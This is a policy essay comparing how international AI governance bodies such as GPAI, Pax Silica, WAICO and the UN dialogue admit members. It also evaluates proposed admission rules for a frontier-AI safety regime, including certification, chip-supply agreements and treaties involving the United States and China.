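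China has an interest in this argument because it is the main target of American chip restrictions. It has also helped keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for a decade. The argument could still be correct. If Chinese developers could pass the same safety tests as American ones, members would struggle to explain how excluding China for its form of government made anyone safer.

Developing countries mainly object to having little or no say. The G7 invited Brazil, India and Kenya as guests to some discussions at its June summit, according to the Associated Press's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Like guests at the FATF, they could comment but could not take part in decisions. Falkner reports that developing countries also reacted strongly to proposals for small climate clubs because they feared exclusion from the negotiations.

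The usual reply is that a body would approve very few safety tests if every country had to agree to each one. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their important decisions publicly and give outsiders a timely opportunity to respond, but they do not think everyone needs a vote. This seems a reasonable minimum for an AI club, though complaints about the FATF suggest that consultation alone may not satisfy countries that have to follow the rules.

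European governments worry about depending on the United States even though they have seats at the G7. Shortly before the G7 summit, the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, citing an unspecified national security concern, and the company suspended access for all its customers. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that Europe and Canada could be in "an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced AI. That month Canada announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies.

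Using access to models as a reward for joining a club is complicated because a supplier could cut off members that follow the rules as well as those that break them. Governments would value access more if the club had a published procedure for suspending access and the supplier could not act alone. The United States might reject such a limit, especially where it saw a threat to its security.

Advocates of selective groups argue that open bodies give cover to governments that don't intend to comply. The United Nations Commission on Human Rights had members notorious for abusing human rights, and Libya chaired it in 2003. Buchanan and Keohane say such members had discredited the commission, which the United Nations replaced in 2006. An AI body open to everyone could likewise let a government advertise its commitment to safety while its laboratories ignored the rules.

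But small groups can provide the same cover. In 2005 the United States and several other governments founded the Asia-Pacific Partnership to cooperate on clean energy, and the Bush administration presented it as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol. Falkner notes that many people saw it as a "laggards' club", because the governments of several key members doubted that climate change required urgent action. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, was open to every state and made heavy demands on all of them. The best protection against insincere members is to require evidence of compliance, which an open body can do as well as a selective one.

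### How governments respond to rules they reject

A powerful government can refuse to follow rules it considers illegitimate. When the EU decided to include all international airlines in its carbon market, the United States, China and India challenged the plan, and the EU later limited it to flights within Europe. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions never faced a challenge under international trade rules, partly, according to Falkner, because all the major economies had agreed to follow the treaty. An AI club's ban on services from untested developers would probably meet much less resistance if China had already accepted the tests.

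Weaker states often comply with rules they don't accept, as many do with the World Trade Organization's trade rules. A club that counts only compliance may therefore overestimate its success. Buchanan and Keohane argue that support based on moral reasons may be more stable than support based on self-interest or fear, because a country's interests can change and threats can lose their force. Unwilling governments are also likely to do only what others can check. This would be a serious weakness in an AI club, which would depend heavily on its members to report incidents that no inspector had discovered.

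The public can influence governments too. Buchanan and Keohane note that mass protests against the World Trade Organization disrupted its meetings and made it politically damaging for governments to support its policies. An AI club could lose a member in the same way if voters came to see its rules as imposed from abroad.

Governments with enough resources can also build a rival institution. In 2014 Keohane and Julia Morse used the term "competitive regime creation" for cases where dissatisfied states set up a new body to challenge the rules or practices of an existing one. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, which closed after five years with little discernible effect on emissions, is arguably an example. The Kyoto Protocol was open to its founders, so exclusion cannot explain why they wanted an alternative. The American government objected to how the protocol divided the burden between rich and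 developing countries.

China may have set up its new AI organisation partly because it was excluded from American-led groups, but it might have wanted a body in which it had more influence anyway. Admitting China to a safety club would therefore not guarantee that it gave up its own organisation. Competition between the two would be most dangerous if the Chinese body approved developers that had failed the club's tests, because governments could then choose the more lenient assessor. If both used the same tests, however, the Chinese body could bring them to countries that would not accept them from the G7.

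## How today's AI groupings admit members

By late 2026, governments that wanted to cooperate on AI could choose from at least eight international bodies. Most require little more than a signature to join, and a few admit only countries the founders invite. The FATF sends foreign experts to check a country's banks before admitting the country, but none of the AI bodies is known to send experts to check how a country's developers test their models.

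| Body | What an entrant needs | Who decides | Members | What entry confers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, within the OECD | Commitment to the OECD's AI principles | Existing members | 44 when it joined the OECD in 2024 | A say in joint research and policy work |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | A public office that evaluates AI | Existing members | 10 at its founding in 2024 | Joint tests and shared methods |
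| Council of Europe AI convention | Acceptance of a human-rights treaty | Negotiating states may sign; every party must agree to invite others | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | A seat in the conference of the parties |
| Pax Silica | Signature of a declaration on supply chains | In practice, the United States | 25 signatories in August 2026 | Faster trade in AI goods, joint projects |
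| Supply-chain pact of November 2026 | No criterion reported | No procedure reported | 9 governments | Joint protection of AI technology |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN membership | Nobody | Every UN member | A chance to speak |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Personal expertise | The General Assembly | 40 individuals | A part in writing its assessments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signature of the founding agreement | No procedure reported | Reportedly 38 founders | Training, common technical standards |

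### Shared principles and a human-rights treaty

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a club with a values test for members. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) note in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that its founders tied its work to human rights and shared democratic values. In July 2024 GPAI became part of the OECD, which put OECD members and GPAI's other members, such as Brazil, India and Serbia, on an equal footing.

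New members of the Global Partnership on AI now have to commit to the OECD's AI principles, a short list of recommendations. Joining the OECD itself is far harder, because a candidate has to adopt many other instruments as well. Brazil has belonged to the partnership since 2020 and is still waiting to join the OECD.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it. The council is a human-rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the convention with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States and Japan, and opened it for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

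States that took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention can sign it without anyone's permission. Once the convention is in force, the council's Committee of Ministers can invite other states to accede, but only if every existing party consents. The treaty sets no criteria for invited states, so a party could block an applicant for any reason, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can.

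The convention has limited depth on frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They also have some freedom in how they deal with private companies, which build nearly all the leading models. A country could ratify and comply with the convention without requiring developers to test models before release.

### The network of testing institutes

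In its daily work, the grouping closest to a frontier-AI safety club is a network of government offices that evaluate AI models. It was founded in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

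The network's members run joint tests and compare their methods. An applicant without technical staff could contribute little, so the network has a kind of capacity test, based on a government's ability to evaluate models rather than its share of the world's chips. Kenya could therefore be a founder although it has no frontier developer. China has many of the necessary experts but was not a founder, and Guey and colleagues classify the network as selecting members for shared values.

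Membership does not give an institute the right to see another country's models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before release because the developers agreed to it. In the autumn of 2026, the US government showed that it could interrupt this arrangement.

### Pax Silica and the November pact

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to finished chips. According to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, officials from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia took part in the launch, while Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD attended as guests. The stated aim was to unite the countries that host the world's most advanced technology companies, which makes technological capacity the test for admission.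 Guest status let Taiwan attend without requiring anyone to recognise it as a state.

Ten countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in a single week in June 2026, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That brought the total to 24, by the count in IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the EU also signed that week. The American think tank ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories by August.

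Some of the newer members would not have fit the original aim. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) lists Kazakhstan alongside India and the Emirates. Kazakhstan has minerals but no leading AI or chip company. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the American ambassador to India, Sergio Gor, had already described the initiative as linking chipmaking to critical minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing. Most countries could claim to have something to offer under a definition that broad.

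Pax Silica evidently has no democracy test, since neither the Emirates nor Kazakhstan would pass one. The European Commission describes the members as "trusted allies and partners", and in practice Washington decides which countries count as trusted. This fits Davis's finding that states admit their friends, although an American official choosing suppliers might pick much the same countries for commercial reasons.

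India signed the Pax Silica declaration within three months of the launch, but it has been trying to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016. The difference shows how much faster a club can grow when no rival holds a veto. However, the Nuclear Suppliers Group also asks its members to refuse profitable sales, while signing the declaration does not oblige India to do anything as costly.

Joining brings practical benefits. IANS mentions two projects, the PAX Pass and the Foundry School. In August the State Department also launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with American allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). A club needs benefits that members can withhold from outsiders, and faster trade is one. Some Indian commentators expected more, describing a club whose members could cut others off from essential parts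 of the chip supply chain. The Carnegie Endowment replies that the State Department always presented the initiative as more about AI than semiconductors.

A second document, the AI Opportunity Statement, deals with AI policy itself. By August, 35 countries had signed it, ten more than had signed the main declaration. ITIF describes it as a commitment to widen access to AI and encourage its use. MLex adds that the signatories promise to favour growth over strict regulation. A signatory could still require safety tests, but a developer that disliked the tests could cite the statement against them. A future safety club would have to recruit many of these governments.

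In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, citing the Financial Times. The group is smaller than Pax Silica, perhaps because its purpose is narrower. A government that hopes to sell minerals or data-centre space to both the United States and China can sign a general declaration on secure supply chains more comfortably than an agreement aimed at China.

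### The order that cut off foreign users

American AI models are among the most valuable things these groupings could share, and the US government showed that it controls access to them when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company had to switch the models off for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

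G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days later. At the opening dinner, several delegates talked with American officials, mainly Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about a possible exemption that would let a limited number of "trusted partners" regain access to the leading American models. One of three diplomats who spoke to Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) for *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* said the partners could be either countries or companies. European governments were particularly interested in Mythos, which is good at finding flaws in software. No European bank had been given access to it, and the EU wanted to study what it could do.

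The scheme would have been an admission rule for the most useful benefit in AI, but the diplomats gave no criterion for trust and expected no statement about it. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported a general promise of cooperation from the summit. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after eighteen days, so there was no longer a ban to exempt anyone from. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) called the order a "weekslong ban".

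In July, however, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that US officials had begun to decide which companies and other bodies could use the newest AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these users themselves, through programmes that gave selected partners early access for cybersecurity work. CNBC's account relies on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases by private companies.

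By September there was a "trusted partner" programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that it gives selected companies access to the most advanced models before the public gets them, and that there is confusion about how the government runs it. The shared name does not prove that the programme grew out of the G7 discussion. Unlike the idea discussed at Evian, the programme admits companies and offers nothing to foreign governments as such.

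Being a close ally did not guarantee Britain access to new American models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies". The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a report in the Telegraph.

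Britain belongs to the G7 and the network of testing institutes, and it took part in the launch of Pax Silica. None of the three groups gave it a procedure for contesting the September request, and it regained access because the American government changed its mind. In the joining condition, if the Emirates value model access at 10 but expect to lose it half the time, that access adds only 5 to *B*.

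The US government also has a serious argument for keeping control of Mythos. Mythos could help attackers as well as banks, and a government that allowed its export would be partly to blame for any resulting harm. Any agreed procedure for suspending access would have to account for this risk.

### The United Nations dialogue and panel

The General Assembly set the terms for the UN's two AI bodies in resolution 79/325 of August 2025. Every UN member can attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The UN secretary-general proposes them, the General Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality. The United States voted against the first list of nominees in February 2026.

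The dialogue is the only body in the table that clearly includes both the United States and China. At its July 2026 meeting, the two countries set out rival approaches, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Americans argued that heavy regulation would prevent breakthroughs, and the Chinese presented their cheap, openly released models as a public good. Meanwhile, the two governments were preparing for their own official AI talks outside all these groupings.

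Because entry is open, nearly every state belongs to the dialogue, but the dialogue has almost no influence over what members do, since attending gives a state no benefit that it could lose by misbehaving. The one significant gap in membership is Taiwan, which has no seat in this most inclusive of the AI bodies because it is not a UN member. It was, however, a guest at the launch of one of the more selective ones.

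The panel avoids some of the problems of admitting states, because a Chinese and an American scientist can agree on what a model can do without committing either government. It could give a future safety club a shared account of the risks. But it has no power to inspect laboratories, and its members depend largely on what developers and governments choose to reveal.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

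China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with a thirteen-point plan for governing AI. For most of a year it had a name, a host city and a stated purpose but no declared members. In June 2026 the Chinese government announced it was speeding up preparations. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as a response to calls from developing countries to narrow the gap in access to AI.

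Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation that upholds the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Pakistan sent its foreign minister and Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

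Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the number of signatories from 29 to 37. Six signed through their ambassadors or other diplomats in China, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was citing 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's blog post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). Either one more country had signed by then, or the original 29 did not include China.

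WAICO requires little of new members, as the late signatories show. Iran is on the FATF's blacklist and under heavy sanctions, and Sudan is in a civil war. Neither had to pass a review of its laws or show that it could supervise an AI developer. China admitted them as readily as Brazil, which has a large economy and an active debate about AI regulation.

Signing does not complete a government's legal membership, because a treaty usually binds governments only after they ratify it. President Xi Jinping announced in July that WAICO had been established. But when the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, Guo described China as "taking the lead", which suggests that most other signatories had not yet ratified it. Guo also spoke of getting the organisation physically up and running, so little work may be under way at its offices so far.

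The official accounts of the agreement focus on its purposes and omit how members will vote, how many ratifications are needed, and whether existing members must approve later applicants. Guo welcomed more countries to join, but that does not set a rule for admitting them. The voting and admission rules matter more than the size of the ceremony. If WAICO works by consensus, Russia will be able to block its decisions, as it already does in the Wassenaar Arrangement. If the host and main funder has a special role, smaller members may find that equal status means little in practice.

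WAICO focuses on access to AI. Its functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities. According to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026), Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, new application centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries.

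Poor countries have good reasons to want all of this. But if China offers the training to every developing country, member or not, the offer gives them no reason to join, let alone to follow a safety rule. China could later reserve the best courses or the cheapest computing power for members, and then offer these benefits in exchange for commitments if it wanted them.

WAICO has little reach over frontier AI outside China. According to Epoch AI's figures, countries other than China and the United States hold only about 18% of the computing power acquired since 2022, and that share includes Japan, the Emirates and most of Europe. WAICO therefore matters for safety mainly because China leads it. If Chinese officials adopted serious tests for their own developers, WAICO could spread those tests to dozens of governments that have no part in the G7's work.

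### A study of fifteen entry rules

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to place WAICO among existing bodies before it had any members. In June 2026 they coded fifteen prominent AI instruments and institutions from public documents. They recorded how each admits members and scored the breadth of its membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal one. They also gave each a point for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

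To measure what each body is for, they scored the emphasis it places on several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Entry code in the study | Instruments and their orientation scores |
|---|---|
| Values-gated | GPAI −1.0; network of safety institutes −1.0; G7 Hiroshima process −1.5; Council of Europe convention −1.5 |
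| Capability-gated | OECD AI principles −1.0 |
| Club | BRICS statement +2.0; Seoul summit −0.5; Bletchley summit −1.0 |
| Regional | African Union strategy +1.5; ASEAN guide 0.0; EU AI Act −2.0 |
| Open to all | WAICO +2.0; China's 2023 initiative +1.5; UNESCO recommendation +1.0; UN dialogue and panel 0.0 |

The four bodies that select for values average −1.25, and the four that are open to all average about +1.1. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would combine three features that no established international body has together: open membership, no test of values and an agenda centred on development. Only China's 2023 initiative, a declaration with no organisation behind it, occupies the same position. They also found that WAICO tied for the weakest machinery of the fifteen, scoring one point out of five, as did the 2023 initiative and the BRICS statement.

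Guey and colleagues' claim that the position is unoccupied depends on a small difference in scores. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to all and scores +1.0, half a point below the 2023 initiative, a gap of one step on one principle. If another reader had given UNESCO 0.5 more for sovereignty, the two would be level, and an established UN body would share the position. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that readers may score individual cases differently and that they have not yet tested how far independent coders would agree.

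The formula is also skewed toward positive scores, since it adds three principles and subtracts two. A body that gave full weight to all five would score 3 − 2 = +1, so zero does not mean balance. Nor does the score show how much weight a body gives to safety. WAICO's +2.0 could result from full marks on all three positive principles combined with either full marks for safety and none for rights, or half marks for each. For a frontier-AI regime, these would be very different organisations.

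Some of the entry codes are hard to defend. Guey and colleagues code the OECD principles as capability-gated, yet any government can adopt them, however small its AI industry. Even full OECD membership depends mainly on like-mindedness and only secondarily on a country's economic weight, and Guey and colleagues themselves group the OECD with bodies that share democratic values. They also code GPAI as values-gated based on its 2020 founding statement, although it has been part of the OECD since 2024. "Adherence open to all" would describe the OECD principles better, but it would put a Western-led, rights-oriented instrument in the same category as WAICO and weaken the contrast between the two camps.

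The "club" category is also odd because it is not one of the four entry codes the study defines. It includes groups with quite different entry rules. BRICS has a fixed membership, while Britain, as host of the 2023 Bletchley summit, chose guests by their importance to the problem and invited both the United States and China. This approach has been one of the few ways to get both countries to sign the same statement on AI safety.

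The study's most significant omission is Pax Silica, an American-led club that was already six months old at the time. Its companion statement promotes growth and wider access to AI and warns against strict regulation. The study's formula would probably give it a positive score, closer to that of the BRICS statement than to that of the G7. In 2026 it is therefore no longer safe to assume that a Western-led AI body is concerned mainly with rights and safety.

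Guey and colleagues made three predictions that we can check against WAICO's founding membership. One was that the members would mainly be developing countries outside the Western-led bodies. This was largely right, as at least 22 of the first 29 members came from Africa and Asia. But it was not a difficult prediction, because reports about which regions China had invited were already circulating.

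They also expected no political condition for entry. Brazil, Cuba and Iran all belong to the same organisation, which supports this, and the only shared standard in the official accounts is the UN Charter. But even a rule that requires only sovereignty would keep out Taiwan.

The third prediction was that few WAICO members would also belong to GPAI. At least two of the 38 do, Brazil and Serbia, but that is a small overlap, so the prediction has held so far. However, Guey and colleagues expected little overlap because they thought states would choose sides, and several founders have declined to do so.

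### States that join on both sides

Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement while the OECD was reviewing its laws. Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed it, also leads Indonesia's bid to join the OECD. Brazil is also an OECD candidate and a WAICO founder, and it belongs to GPAI. Both countries are asking the OECD to certify their commitment to democracy and open markets while helping to found WAICO, which isn't concerned with either.

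Kazakhstan belongs to both the main American-led grouping, Pax Silica, and the main Chinese-led one, WAICO. It was on the list of Pax Silica members by 25 June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Georgia was among the first signatories of the Council of Europe's convention, which includes commitments to human rights and democracy, and joined WAICO in July.

These governments can consistently join clubs on both sides because each membership brings some benefit, such as investors' confidence, easier trade or training for engineers, and none yet requires much in return. When *C* is close to zero, a state should join every club that offers it any benefit. Overlapping membership is therefore weak evidence of which rules Indonesia or Kazakhstan would follow if the two sides' rules conflicted.

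Overlapping membership could still help a safety regime. Brazilian and Indonesian officials will attend meetings with Western experts and with Chinese experts, and could argue in both for the same tests and the same definition of a serious incident. They could do this without persuading either side to admit the other. Their influence would be modest, because neither country hosts a frontier developer.

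The arrangement depends on both powers tolerating it. IANS suggests that other countries may follow Kazakhstan's example, but warns of a Cold War-style division if governments have to align with one camp. The November pact suggests how that could happen. If the United States began to require its partners to keep Chinese technology out of their data centres, Kazakhstan could no longer treat its two memberships as separate. Indonesia would face less immediate pressure, since the OECD's reviews concern Indonesia's own laws, but any OECD member could object to its WAICO membership when voting on its accession.

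## Proposed admission rules for a frontier-AI safety regime

Indonesia and Kazakhstan can belong to both American-led and Chinese-led groupings because neither kind requires much of them. A regime that controlled what developers may train would require a great deal, so its founders would have to be more careful about whom they admitted. The existing proposals differ most over China, which one includes as a founder and another deliberately leaves out.

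### Certifying any country that meets a standard

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify by putting the organisation's safety rules into law and showing that its regulator could enforce them. The rules might require a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and another to run a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The applicant's form of government and the size of its AI industry would not matter, so this is a commitment test. A country that could not afford its own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

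Certified countries would refuse AI products whose supply chain passed through an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that adopt these restrictions. Usually, governments that want to punish a violator have to find the political will each time, and each hopes the others will bear the cost. If the restrictions are already in every certified country's law, they apply by default, and a government that wants to spare the violator has to get the rules changed. But if one large market left, others could follow.

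The organisation would remove a country by withdrawing its certificate. A group of like-minded states could found it and admit others later. Some board seats would go to the countries with the most advanced AI industries, and others to countries without such an industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly gives some board seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

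This plan borrows from aviation. The American aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and can ban the airlines of those that don't. Accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the organisation, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. Bans may also be harder to enforce in AI, because a developer can deliver a model as a download, while an airline has to land its planes somewhere.

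### Selling chips only to compliant countries

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes restricting access to chips instead of markets. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check whether countries followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell the most advanced chips only to countries that passed. If a country later failed, members would stop sales until it complied again.

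The agreement needs few founders, because the companies that dominate the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in that chain have one to three suppliers, while each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield adds that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months. Members therefore keep some leverage after delivery, since a developer has to keep buying chips to stay at the frontier.

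Belfield would build these institutions in phases. Government testing institutes first evaluate models together and agree on methods. International summits then turn the methods into common safeguards, and the agency checks published documents before it tries to inspect data centres. Meanwhile, chipmakers register each advanced chip, auditors trace where the chips went, and chips made later carry hardware that can confirm their location. Members withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last phase.

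This gradual approach requires little of governments at the start, but Belfield acknowledges that it could take years or decades. The IAEA agreed on its model for inspections about thirteen years after its founding. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger over export controls and American fear of espionage. In theory, China could qualify for chips by accepting the safeguards, a better prospect than it has under the present controls.

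### A treaty founded by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI far more intelligent than humans is likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval on site from both American and Chinese inspectors.

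The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could add members. Other countries would join by accepting the same limits but would have no vote on the council. Amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed to them, so India or the Netherlands could be bound by a rule it had never approved. Taiwan could follow the agreement without signing it, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

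Under the draft treaty, members would deny AI chips to countries that had not joined. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The council could order a member that broke the rules to accept more monitoring or give up hardware. The draft does not list expulsion as a penalty, which is sensible because an expelled state would no longer be bound by the limits. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to hand over or disable all its large groups of chips during that time.

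### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let large-scale AI development continue unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. Government safety institutes would choose a computing threshold, test models above it during training and decide whether to pause their development. The developer's home government would enforce the pause. The treaty would ideally cover military AI, which Trager and colleagues leave out. Otherwise, a government could escape the rules by moving a laboratory into its defence ministry.

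Scholefield and colleagues write that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. They propose no vote on applicants and no way to remove a member. They consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives for other countries to join.

This treaty depends almost entirely on the safety institutes' judgement. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe, and rewording the questions can change a model's results. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. If American and Chinese testers disagreed about a model, the treaty would have no way to settle the dispute.

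### A coalition without China

At the G7 summit in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly urged governments to form a US-led coalition without China. Also at the summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum. A forum could include China, but if it only discussed standards, it would affect developers little more than the United Nations dialogue has.

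Belfield offers a more detailed plan for a coalition, in which American allies that are liberal democracies would pool money to train frontier models together. Belfield's examples of members include Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not India or the Emirates. The plan is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts partner countries into three tiers by how much they pay. A country's tier affects how much technology it receives and how soon it gets its aircraft.

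The United States would probably decide who could join a coalition of aligned countries and who had to leave, since it would supply most of the computing power. Members would find it easier to share secrets, and fewer governments would have to agree before work could start. But Trager and colleagues warn that such a club would undermine the standards' legitimacy in other countries and make those countries less likely to comply.

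### Five states under three tests

The table applies the tests to the United States, China, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and India. The capacity test appears twice because its result depends on what counts as capacity, and the commitment test appears twice to separate promises from inspections.

| Test | Who gets in | Who is left out | Missing state that could defeat the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
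| Values: is it a democracy? | United States, Netherlands, India | China, Emirates | China |
| Capacity: does it have leading developers? | United States, China | Netherlands, Emirates, India | Netherlands, by selling chipmaking machines to outsiders |
| Capacity: does it have developers, chipmaking or very large data centres? | United States, China, Netherlands, perhaps the Emirates | India for now | None at first, but later India |
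| Commitment: will it sign? | All that sign | All that refuse | United States or China, if either refuses |
| Commitment: will it accept inspection? | All that admit inspectors | All that refuse | United States or China, if either refuses |

Whether the Netherlands passes a capacity test depends on how capacity is defined. It has no leading developer and little computing power, so most measures would exclude it. Yet it makes the advanced lithography machines used to produce chips, which Belfield lists among the few choke points in the supply chain. The Netherlands should also pass a commitment test relatively easily, since EU law already treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk.

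Outside the regime, the Emirates and India could do harm by becoming what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a place where developers go to avoid the rules. Neither could do so quickly without imported chips. India's response to a demand for inspections is hard to predict, because it accepts foreign reviews of its banks but has refused full inspection of its nuclear facilities.

China's absence would matter much sooner than India's. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A regime could therefore start without India and recruit it later, but it would have almost no time to do the same with China.

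The United States could also refuse inspection. Its government tried to delay Britain's tests of American models, so it would presumably be even less willing to admit Chinese inspectors.

### Three events that would test each proposal

| Proposal | A capable state applies but refuses inspection | A member breaks the rules | The standard must tighten within months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | It gets no certificate and loses trade | It loses its certificate | The organisation revises the standard, then each country changes its own rules |
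| Chip agreement | It gets no advanced chips | Chip sales stop until it complies | Governments negotiate at summits held every six to twelve months |
| US–China treaty | It may not own large groups of chips | The council agrees on a penalty, or a member acts alone | The treaty's director-general can act at once, for 30 days |
| Pause treaty | No set response | Its own government has to order the pause | Safety institutes revise the threshold |
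| Coalition without China | Members decide case by case | The United States cuts it off | The United States can act quickly, but China is not bound |

The penalties for refusing inspection would work well against the Emirates, which cannot fill their planned data centres without foreign chips, but less well against China, which already does without most of those chips.

China might be able to join under certification, because the international organisation would assess its regulator and leave the regulator to deal with the laboratories. China might accept that more readily than foreign inspectors at its developers' offices. But if the regulator knew that a Chinese model was dangerous and kept quiet, an audit of its procedures might well miss the problem. The coalition's members, by contrast, could be tempted to excuse a friendly applicant such as the Emirates from inspections, especially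 if they wanted to build data centres there.

All the proposals could cope with a small violator, but an American developer that trained a banned model with its government's approval would be harder to deal with. Under certification, the other members' laws would require them to stop importing American AI products. Their companies might depend on those products by then, so the members would probably change the laws instead. The Dutch and Japanese governments could block sales of chipmaking machines, but existing factories would keep running.

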